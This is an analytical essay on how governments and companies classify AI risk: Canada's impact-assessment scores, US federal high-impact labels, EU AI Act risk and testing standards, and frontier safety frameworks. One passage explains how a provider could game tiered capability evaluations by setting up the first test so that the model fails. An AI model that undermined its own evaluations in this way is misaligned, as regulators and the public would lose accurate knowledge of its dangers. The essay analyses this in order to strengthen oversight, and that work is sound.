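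### Canada: a score instead of a judgement

Canada tried to replace judgement in classification with a numerical score. Before a federal department fully or partly automates an administrative decision, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, sets out the scoring. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, on subjects such as the kind of decision, its effect on people's rights and income, and the data. The total is the raw impact score. The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points, on subjects such as whom it consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail, and how people can challenge a decision.

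If the mitigation answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points (62 of 77), the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Score | Highest raw score in the level, no deduction | Highest raw score in the level, with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0 to 25% | 42 | 49 |
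| II, moderate impact | 26 to 50% | 84 | 99 |
| III, high impact | 51 to 75% | 126 | 149 |
| IV, very high impact | 76 to 100% | 169 | 169 |

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, some duties apply at every level, including testing, legal advice before development, and a way to contest decisions. Others become stricter at higher levels. At Level I, a department needs no peer review and does not have to notify the people affected. The largest step comes between Levels II and III. A system at Level II may decide a case by itself, but at Level III and above a person must make the final decision.

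A hypothetical department wants software to decide applications for emergency housing grants. The assessment gives it 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the type of decision, 30 for impact and 30 for data. The total is 94 points, or 56 per cent, which puts the system at Level III. Its mitigation answers earn 61 points, one short of what it needs for a deduction. The department then consults one more group, which we assume adds a point, and the deduction lowers the score from 94 to 79.9, or 47 per cent. The system drops to Level II and is allowed to refuse a family without an official deciding the case.

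The extra consultation may have been worthwhile, but it did not make a wrong refusal less harmful or, on its own, less likely. The deduction is the same whichever risks the mitigation addresses, so good privacy paperwork can offset a high score for the impact on people's housing. The threshold also discourages mitigation that would not take a department across it. A department with 20 mitigation points gets no credit for reaching 60, and one with 62 gets no more for reaching 77. For a system with a raw score of 60, the deduction makes no difference because the score stays within Level II either way.

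Not knowing the answer to a risk question also lowers a department's result, because departments must select the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. A department that has never studied how its errors affect different groups can therefore score better than one that has. The department fills in the form itself, though the Treasury Board can ask for documents that support an answer and its staff oversee compliance.

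Publication limits gaming. Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, and they must publish the final version. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload lists a raw score of 30, 29 mitigation points and Level I. Anyone can check that the mitigation score is too low for a deduction and that the level follows from the raw score. The questionnaire answers are also public, so a claimant's lawyer can compare them with what officials do.

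The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer for its review of the scheme. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he uses the assessments to understand how the immigration department's systems affect decisions about his clients. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress. They have repeatedly revised its questions and scoring. An earlier version in the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* entry had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation, so a Level II from that period does not mean quite the same as a Level II today. Interviews like these show that people use the register, but not how often departments score themselves too low. Measuring that would require somebody independent to answer the questionnaire again for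 the same systems.

### US federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first told US agencies how to classify their AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10. Agencies had to apply minimum practices, such as testing, impact assessment and monitoring, to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. AI counted as affecting rights or safety if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. OMB also listed sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants and forecasting crime, and presumed that AI used for them affected rights or safety if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption. The officer had to assess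 the risk of the particular system and send OMB the reasons and evidence within 30 days.

In April 2025, OMB replaced this memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It merged the two classes into a single "high-impact" class and reminded agencies that risk practices should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk". It kept the "principal basis" test but rewrote the presumption. OMB now presumes that a listed use is high-impact where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this is circular, because the agency must concede the point in dispute before the presumption applies. Agencies have not read it that way, and an official who removes a listed use from the class must still give written reasons. But the new wording encourages agencies to start with a narrower question than the old wording, which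 covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome.

Agencies have several ways to avoid the minimum practices, and these differ greatly in how much trouble they cause.

| Way out | Who decides | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Notify the Chief AI Officer in writing; show OMB the reasons if it asks; publish a summary |
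| Waiver of a practice for a high-impact use | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate | Assess the specific risks; report to OMB within 30 days; recertify every year; publish a summary |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | Keep it small and short; let people opt in or out where possible; apply the practices where practicable |

Both memos let the officer waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", so their wording does not support the finding in Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that the new grounds for a waiver are broader and more permissive. Rebutting the presumption did become easier. It used to require the Chief AI Officer's personal involvement and a report to OMB every time. An agency that wants to escape a burdensome practice now has little reason to seek a waiver if it can argue that the AI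 is not a principal basis for any decision or action.

The records fit this account. Under the old memo, agencies that could not comply in time asked for more time, and OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). Under the new one, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy had one of the few waivers in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. It had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not have to follow the practice it waived. By contrast, agencies found that 110 listed uses were not high-impact, which took them out of the class.

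### What the federal inventories show

These counts come from the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include a use when in doubt and forbids them to withhold one to avoid embarrassment. The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact, or 12.3 per cent, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, or 16.5 per cent. Part of the fall in share comes from NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425 after a change in reporting, with only one classed as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is still only about 14 per cent.

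Agencies ruled out 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Even if all 445 uses they classified as high-impact were on OMB's list, they would have rejected the presumption in about one case in five. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, objected that a high-impact system usually informs a person, which makes it hard to say what the main basis was. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is easier to apply, but it would also cover a spelling checker in a caseworker's word processor, so it would need exceptions.

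Brookings also followed individual systems from one year to the next, and could match just over 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Agencies gave the "principal basis" reason for more than half of the 32. Eight other uses gained the stricter label. Most labels therefore stayed the same through a change of government and of wording, which is evidence against the idea that agencies reclassify at will. But the downgrades included tools that triage threats at FBI field offices, which can matter a great deal because they affect which threat an agent reads first, even if they aren't the basis of any formal decision.

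The share of AI uses classified as high-impact varies far more between agencies than it did from year to year. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, of which 215 were at Veterans Affairs, where they made up 59 per cent of the inventory. The Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the department had ruled that thirteen other uses were not high-impact, although they were on OMB's list. One of them, which runs on Palantir's software, extracts details about parents from notices that border officials send when they separate a child from its family. The department had called it safety-impacting a year earlier, but now argues that the tool only pulls data from scanned notices and checks them for completeness.

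That may be right. A tool that copies a name from a form into a database makes no decisions, and FedScoop did not establish that the department had misclassified anything. But if the tool misses a phone number, an official may be slower to trace a parent. The way a tool is described also matters. In 2024 the department listed one that reviewed reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions extracting data and checking completeness but not recommending priorities. A reader of the inventory cannot tell whether the department removed that function or stopped describing it.

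Agencies had until April 2026 to complete the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop those uses, and some labels changed around that time. FedScoop found that the Environmental Protection Agency had relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Veterans Affairs kept its labels but moved four uses out of deployment and filled in the required fields for the remaining 90. Relabelling an office assistant is probably a correction, since few people would call it a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Still, the deadline gave agencies a reason to correct labels only downwards.

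Keeping the high-impact label did not guarantee that a system had the required safeguards. In the inventory that Brookings studied, more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. Both the classification and the gaps were public, but neither had consequences for the agency until the April deadline. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had still not posted updated inventories when FedScoop checked after the deadline.

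### How hiring software passes the federal test

In August 2026, the government's personnel office interpreted the "principal basis" test loosely when it advised agencies on the same kind of software that New York's law covers (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). Résumé screening is on OMB's list, so agencies start from the presumption that it is high-impact. The office says it generally is not if the AI extracts and summarises an applicant's documents and an official then reviews the whole file, reaches an independent conclusion and justifies it from the documents.

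A nominal human check is not enough under the guidance. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without going through the record, or give written reasons that merely restate the AI's, the output is a principal basis for the decision and the use is high-impact. This is a better test than New York's, because it depends on what supplied the justification rather than on the weight the employer assigned to the output on paper. It is also much harder to verify. An agency classifies the system once, before use, but whether the classification is correct depends on what hundreds of officials do with thousands of files. If every official reads every file in full, the AI saves little time, so the condition that keeps the system out of the class is also the one a busy office is most likely to drop. The guidance does require agencies to record the official's independent conclusion for some uses,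 which would at least give an auditor something to sample.

The same ranking software can therefore be high-risk under EU rules, outside New York's law if the interview counts for more than the ranking, and not high-impact under US federal rules if the official's reasons stand on their own. Each authority assesses the human's role differently, and the organisation using the software is usually the one that describes that role.

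### What brought mistakes to light

Public registers did most to expose doubtful classifications, but only where organisations had to list the systems they had exempted. US agencies must show which listed uses they exempted, so reporters could find the tool for separated families and ask why its label had changed. New York employers publish nothing when they decide that the law does not cover them, so 391 searches could not establish whether employers that published nothing were complying with the law or evading it. Under the AI Act, providers that use the filter must list the exempted system, as US agencies must, but those that decide their product has no listed use need not publish anything, like the New York employers.

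A register shows what was decided, but not whether the decision was wrong. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to FedScoop that the health department's justifications were only two sentences long. Canada publishes far more, including each answer that produced the score, so an outsider can dispute a particular answer instead of guessing at the reasoning. Consistent records also matter, because an agency that renames a tool can still make its earlier label hard to find. Brookings had to match federal systems by name because some lacked a permanent identifier.

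Only the outside auditors in New York checked an authority's work against the evidence, and they found 17 potential problems where the authority had found one. Complaints had almost no effect, because the people with a reason to complain did not know about the software and the helpline sent most test callers elsewhere. To reach firms that had stayed silent, the auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that appeared to use or sell hiring software. This method requires neither a register nor an applicant who knows what happened. The city declined to adopt a similar process.

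## How much risk reduction and testing is enough

A provider that accepts that its system is high-risk must then decide how much protection is enough. Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, adopt measures against them and test the result. Under Article 9(5), the measures are sufficient when the residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The clause does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides.

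Article 16, in its current wording as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the provider to ensure that its system meets the requirements and to demonstrate this if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provider therefore decides first what is acceptable and must be able to defend that decision later.

A provider can try to limit which risks it has to reduce before deciding how far to reduce them. Article 9(3) confines the whole article to risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving adequate technical information. A provider might therefore argue that the article does not cover a risk that is hard to reduce. The argument is weak, because a provider can reduce almost any risk a little by warning its customers. A provider might also rely on Article 9(2), which requires it to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse but asks for measures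 only against risks that arise when customers use the system as intended. Read alone, this would let a provider study misuse without preventing it. Article 9(5) suggests otherwise, since it requires the provider to reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, including those from misuse.

### Three places to stop

Engineers and courts have long had to decide when a dangerous thing is safe enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) compared the two groups' answers in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law.

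The strictest standard requires the provider to reduce risk "as far as possible", which means taking every measure that lowers the risk, whatever it costs. A second standard, "as low as reasonably practicable" or ALARP, comes from English workplace safety law. It excuses the provider only from measures whose burden is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk, and some safety regulators accept a larger disproportion where the risk is larger. Under the most lenient standard, reasonableness in negligence law, a court weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of the precaution and the usefulness it would destroy. For example, a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would save many lives, but no legislature adopts one because it would make cars nearly useless.

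A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates how far apart these standards can be. Employers run 100,000 applications a year through it, and it ranks 1,000 suitable people so low that nobody interviews them. The developer can retrain the model on data from people with more varied careers, send borderline applications to a recruiter who cannot see the ranking, or run a second model built by a different team and flag every disagreement. The example assumes that the effects of these measures add up and that the company values each lost interview at €500.

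| Measure | Yearly cost | Lost interviews prevented | Cost of preventing one | Benefit at €500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | €50,000 | 400 | €125 | €200,000 |
| Review without the ranking | €200,000 | 200 | €1,000 | €100,000 |
| Second model | €1,500,000 | 100 | €15,000 | €50,000 |

On a plain comparison of cost and benefit, the company only retrains the model, because the review costs twice its benefit. That leaves 600 lost interviews a year. ALARP has no fixed figure for gross disproportion, but if it means a cost more than three times the benefit, the company must also add the review, which leaves 400. It may refuse the second model, which costs thirty times its benefit. Under "as far as possible" the company must take all three measures, which leaves 300, and it still has no clear reason to stop, since a third model might catch a few more. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise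 the standard because a provider can always add one more measure.

The company can change two of these results without touching the product, by changing the value it puts on a lost interview. At €2,000, the comparison of cost and benefit also requires the review. The second model becomes compulsory above €15,000 under that standard and above €5,000 under ALARP. Only "as far as possible" needs no valuation. Its main attraction is that a company cannot respectably justify doing less by putting a low value on other people's job prospects.

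Taken literally, though, the strict standard has absurd results. The company could prevent every lost interview by making its tool reject nobody. Such a tool would be easy to build but useless to an employer. EU medical device law avoids this problem by defining "as far as possible" to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a maker of electrosurgical equipment need not cut the power below the level at which the equipment works. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act borrowed the phrase but left out the definition.

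### What happened with medical devices

The international standard for medical device risk management had treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. After the European Commission objected in 2010, the European edition was changed to exclude any "room for economic considerations", so for some years device makers in Europe could not take cost into account.

According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the organisations that certify devices reported that nobody now knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept "state of the art" measures, which seems to have meant current good practice in the industry, as proof that a maker had reduced risk as far as possible. This evidence comes from trade guidance and commentary, so it cannot show how many firms hid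 their calculations, but it gives a reason to doubt that stricter wording produces stricter conduct.

The largest firms can also change what counts as current good practice. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in releasing AI products, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If smaller providers base their idea of good practice on what such companies do, a commercial decision by one large firm lowers the legal standard for everyone else.

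Reasonableness also has critics, whose case Fraser and Bello y Villarino set out. To weigh a precaution, someone must decide how much weight to give an applicant's interest in a fair hearing. Judges find this hard, and some scholars think the "reasonable person" merely disguises the judge's own preferences. Under Article 9, a company's engineers make the same decision before the product is on sale, and the company gains if they give the applicant's interest little weight. The Commission itself wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

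Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that the strict standard passes the political choice to standards bodies and industry custom, where fewer people see it. They would resolve doubts in favour of caution, preferably through ALARP, and give regulators and affected people a say in what counts as acceptable. Their criticism of the strict standard is persuasive, but their own proposal depends on institutions that the final law only partly provides.

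### The compromise in the final text

The legislators replaced "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" in the requirement to reduce risk through design and development. They did not adopt the Parliament's requirements that risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable, that providers involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, or that providers weigh measures against the system's benefits.

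The wording "technically feasible" does not by itself take cost into account, so the hiring company would have to build its second model. But neighbouring provisions make cost relevant. Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider may "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Article 8 requires compliance "taking into account" the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which should be enough to free the company from having to adopt a tool that rejects nobody.

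A reading close to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") fits these provisions best. It lets providers consider cost, as "reasonably" suggests, but requires them to give it less weight than harm, as "technically feasible" suggests. No court has ruled on this, and a provider facing an expensive measure will prefer a plain comparison of cost and benefit.

Even after taking the right measures, the provider must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Suppose the 400 people whom the tool still overlooks each year are mostly applicants who took several years off to care for a relative. The company may have taken every measure that ALARP requires, yet the residual risk could still be unacceptable. It would then not be allowed to sell the system as it stands.

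### Putting a figure on harm

The hiring example depended entirely on the €500 figure. In their August 2026 paper on risk under the Act, Gasiola and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to defend. Some harms, like the loss of control over personal data, leave no visible trace. People value the same loss differently. A harm may also appear much later, as when a rejected applicant takes a worse job and earns less for years.

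Harm to some rights is easier to express in money than harm to others. Judges do sometimes put a price on a right, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, however, the Commission concluded that it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, for example from low to very high, and deriving the order from how courts have resolved conflicts between rights. This is more honest than assigning a false monetary value, but it helps the hiring company less, since a ranking cannot show whether 200 lost interviews are worth €200,000.

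The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity. The obvious method is to multiply them. Suppose the hiring tool has two hazards, scored on an invented scale. Lost interviews cause 1,000 harms a year of severity 1, for a risk score of 1,000. A leak of applicants' health data has severity 100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, for a score of 100. The leak therefore scores a tenth as high as the lost interviews, and a provider that accepts any risk below 500 could ignore it. A provider that looks at severity first would have to deal with the leak before estimating its probability.

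Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies ranking severity above probability, while also weighing the system's benefits and the costs of regulation. Their best evidence is the list of prohibited practices, several of which are illegal however rarely they cause harm. The argument is weaker for the provider's own risk management, because Article 9 does not rank severity above probability. They also suggest that a system with a listed use may stop being classed as high-risk if harm proves improbable, but the Commission's draft guidelines do not allow this.

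Because test results are uncertain, the provider can also choose whether to rely on its best estimate of the error rate or a more cautious one. Suppose that the company tests 2,000 past applications and finds no case of a particular error. Its best estimate of the error rate may be zero. But if the true rate were 0.15 per cent, which would mean 150 errors in a year's 100,000 applications, a test of that size would still find no errors about one time in twenty. If the company has set its limit at 0.1 per cent, it passes using the estimate of zero and fails using 0.15 per cent. To pass on the cautious estimate, it would need about 3,000 tests with no errors.

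Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so a company cannot look at its results and then pick a limit those results meet. But the company still picks the limit, and the clause does not specify whether the best estimate or the cautious one has to meet it. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving the method to providers invites "risk hacking", choosing whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. They recommend that providers report the probability of harm under several interpretations, which would at least show an inspector how much the estimate depends on the method.

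### From the provider to the court

Harmonised standards were supposed to narrow these choices. Following one creates a presumption of compliance only for the requirements it covers, and only once the EU's Official Journal has published its reference. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's researchers reported that only the standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026.

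The standard on risk management is still a draft. Its working group finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, opened in May 2026. The public in Germany could comment until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the notice of the draft from DIN, the national standards body. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, providers of systems with a listed use will have about eight months to apply the standard before their duties begin in December 2027.

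CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires each provider to set its own objective criteria for acceptable risk and does not fix a level itself. The provider writes a policy for setting these criteria, sets them for each risk and for the system as a whole, estimates the risks, applies controls and evaluates the remaining risk. A standard that covers everything from exam software to border control could hardly have fixed one number. It could have specified a stopping rule instead. Another option was to set levels for particular uses, but the standard's scope excludes that.

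An inspector could use parts of the draft against a lax provider. According to iTeh Standards' sample of the text, it defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the provider's own appetite for risk is the wrong measure. Harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person affected never notices and loses nothing by it. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from rights that the law allows others to restrict under certain conditions. However, its annex on acceptability criteria for fundamental rights is only informative, and the draft describes consulting affected people as "useful".

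Its definition of "state of the art" is what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology, which brings back the problem that medical device makers had. The problem may be worse for AI. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that nobody had previously used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Lift makers can use generations of accident records to judge what good practice achieves, while makers of ranking software have few comparable records on discrimination.

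Before the Act passed, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that it "effectively delegates political decisions" to the standards organisations. The draft suggests that these organisations have mostly declined to make those decisions and left them to providers. This avoids having a technical committee fix the public's level of risk, but it also lets two competing hiring tools follow the standard with different limits for the same error.

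The drafting process is hard for outsiders to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to open it up. Faster drafting makes this more difficult. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which AI standards that receive a positive enquiry can skip the final formal vote, and the committee then leaves the comments for the next edition. If that happens with the risk management standard, a trade union's objection to how it treats acceptable risk would not affect the version that providers first use.

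For most listed uses, no outsider checks the provider's judgement before sale. Where the law requires a notified body, it can check that the criteria exist, rest on evidence and match the test results. But because the standard sets no level, the body has little basis for telling a provider that its criteria are too loose. The device certifiers who did not know where to stop were in much the same position.

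A market surveillance authority gets involved next, usually after something has gone wrong. Its easiest case is against a provider that exceeded its own limit. If the hiring company promised an error rate below 0.1 per cent and its logs record 0.4 per cent, the authority does not have to argue about what level of risk is acceptable. Providers therefore have a reason to set a generous limit at the start, since the authority must then argue that society would not accept that limit. Following the standard is not a complete defence, because Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

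A provider can challenge such an order in court, but there the authority has the advantage, because the court reviews the authority's decision and courts tend to leave regulators some room on complex technical questions. The provider therefore has the most freedom before any authority examines its system and the least once the dispute reaches court. How many disputes get that far will depend on how many systems the authorities have the staff to examine.

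### Oversight "commensurate" with risk

Human oversight is one way a provider can reduce residual risk, and Article 14(3) requires it to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. These factors can call for different levels of oversight. A tool that only makes recommendations has little autonomy, but if a recruiter has 170 hours a year to check 20,000 of them, each gets about 30 seconds and is close to being a decision.

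Under Article 14(4), the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which is a second scaling clause. This flexibility makes sense because a stop button matters far more for a machine that moves than for a program that produces one ranked list a week. But it also lets a provider describe any missing function as inappropriate for its product.

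The Act lets the provider build oversight into the system, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The cheapest choice is to tell the customer in the instructions to have a trained person review every output. Article 14(1) limits this tactic by requiring the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. A screen that shows a score without reasons would probably fail that test, however careful the instructions are. But the provider, who decides how much review the product needs, cannot control whether an employer hires enough people to do it.

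A provider can also count the same human oversight twice. Suppose the hiring company assumes that recruiters will catch 80 per cent of the tool's mistakes, and so finds the residual risk low. It then argues that light oversight is commensurate with that low risk. But light oversight will not catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so the company can no longer rely on its finding of low risk. To avoid this circular reasoning, the company would have to decide on the oversight first, measure what reviewers catch under it and only then judge the remaining risk. Article 14(2) is consistent with this order, because it describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers oversight together with logging and transparency, separately from the draft on risk management.

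### How much testing the AI Office may demand

For general-purpose AI models, much of the argument about what is enough concerns what the regulator can demand. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must evaluate systemic risks. No harmonised standard exists for these evaluations, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It refers providers to a voluntary code of practice instead. When the AI Office demands a particular test, the demand must be legally proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced.

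Mougan and colleagues tried to turn those steps into a method in a February 2026 article in *Science*, which followed a series of workshops that the AI Office held. The two lead authors and several others work at the Office but write in a personal capacity. Their co-authors come from universities, evaluation groups and research institutes. The article gives the fullest account so far of how EU officials might reason about the question.

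A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. One proposal lists four criteria for this. The test should be realistic, so a test of hacking ability should include the noise and missing information of real systems. It should be sensitive, so models should not all score near 100 per cent or all score near zero. It should also be specific to the risk and rigorous in its measurement. How far a test must meet each criterion depends on the case.

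A test fails the necessity requirement if another test gives at least as much information for less burden. Burden means money, computing power, staff time and interference with the provider's business. The tests that pass form what economists call a Pareto frontier, where a regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden.

Suppose that four tests cost €10,000, €50,000, €80,000 and €200,000, and score 3, 6, 5 and 9 for the information they give. The regulator may not demand the €80,000 test, because the €50,000 one is cheaper and gives more information. None of the other three has an alternative that is both cheaper and more informative, so necessity gives no reason to choose between them. Real tests also differ in other respects. If the €80,000 test is the most realistic of the four, necessity no longer rules it out unless somebody decides that the extra realism does not matter.

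In the balancing step, the regulator decides how much testing to require by weighing a test's information against its burden, given the model's estimated risk, the confidence in that estimate and the provider's capacity. To avoid demanding too much at once, Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one.

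They illustrate the method with the example of an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and they compare three existing evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the model faces | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code with planted flaws, and direct access to the relevant segments | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
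| BountyBench | Conditions closer to those of security experts, with tasks from across an attack | How far along an attack the model gets, and where it fails | Higher, because several systems must work together |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, from discovery to exploitation | The most precise and realistic measure of the three | Apparently the highest |

All three are necessary in the technical sense, since each can give a level of information that neither of the others gives at lower cost. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first and one of the others if the model does well. The comparison is qualitative, with no costs in euros or scores for information. Mougan and colleagues say that choosing the right balance takes a "normative judgment". They also leave open two hard questions for a regulator, namely how much information is the minimum and when two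 tests count as equally good.

A provider can game tiered testing by setting up the first test poorly. How well a test works depends on its setup, including the tools and prompts the model receives and the number of attempts. A provider that allows few tools and few attempts is more likely to see its model fail, and a failure at this stage can end the testing. Mougan and colleagues rightly require that a model fail "convincingly and unambiguously", but an outsider can check this only if the provider reports how hard it tried to make the model succeed.

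### Small providers with dangerous models

The method's treatment of size is its most contestable part. Mougan and colleagues hold that burden "is not absolute" and that the regulator should weigh it against the provider's size and capacity. A €2 million evaluation would take 20% of the yearly budget of a firm that spends €10 million, but only 0.02% for one that spends €10 billion. If the regulator balances burden against information in each case, the small firm may face a lighter test for the same model. An attacker who obtains the model gains as much from it regardless of which firm trained it, so the lighter test would leave the public knowing less about an equal danger.

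Under the method, the regulator should consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", so a company that spent nearly all its money on training and hired nobody to run safety tests should get little relief. The regulator should also consider how the provider releases the model, which matters when a small firm lets anyone download it. Training a model of this class is very expensive, so few firms that do it are likely to be too poor to test it, although some may have few staff.

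Mougan and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which binds EU authorities and favours caution where science is uncertain. To reconcile it with proportionality, they say that testing until the evaluators have adequate confidence in the risk estimate should carry "considerable weight". This would meet the objection if adequate confidence means the same for every provider, because a small firm could then reach it more cheaply or with help, but could not stop testing before it did.

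Even an interest given considerable weight can be outweighed, so a regulator could decide in a particular case that the burden on a struggling firm matters more. The suitability step gives a stronger basis for rejecting weak tests, because a test that provides less than the minimum information is unsuitable regardless of what it costs or who pays. But the method leaves that minimum to be decided case by case. Unless the AI Office sets it solely according to how dangerous the model is, a small provider can still argue that its size justifies a weaker test.

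## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

Before the AI Office existed, developers of the most advanced AI models had begun writing their own proportionality clauses in safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to promised safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

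### From capability to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it became dangerous. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can turn unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems into working attacks without human help.

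OpenAI runs automated evaluations to see whether a model is near a capability threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can order slower and deeper tests. It judges the evidence as a whole, so a test score alone does not decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold must have, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

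OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". An attack that killed two hundred people would fall below it, although other OpenAI policies might apply.

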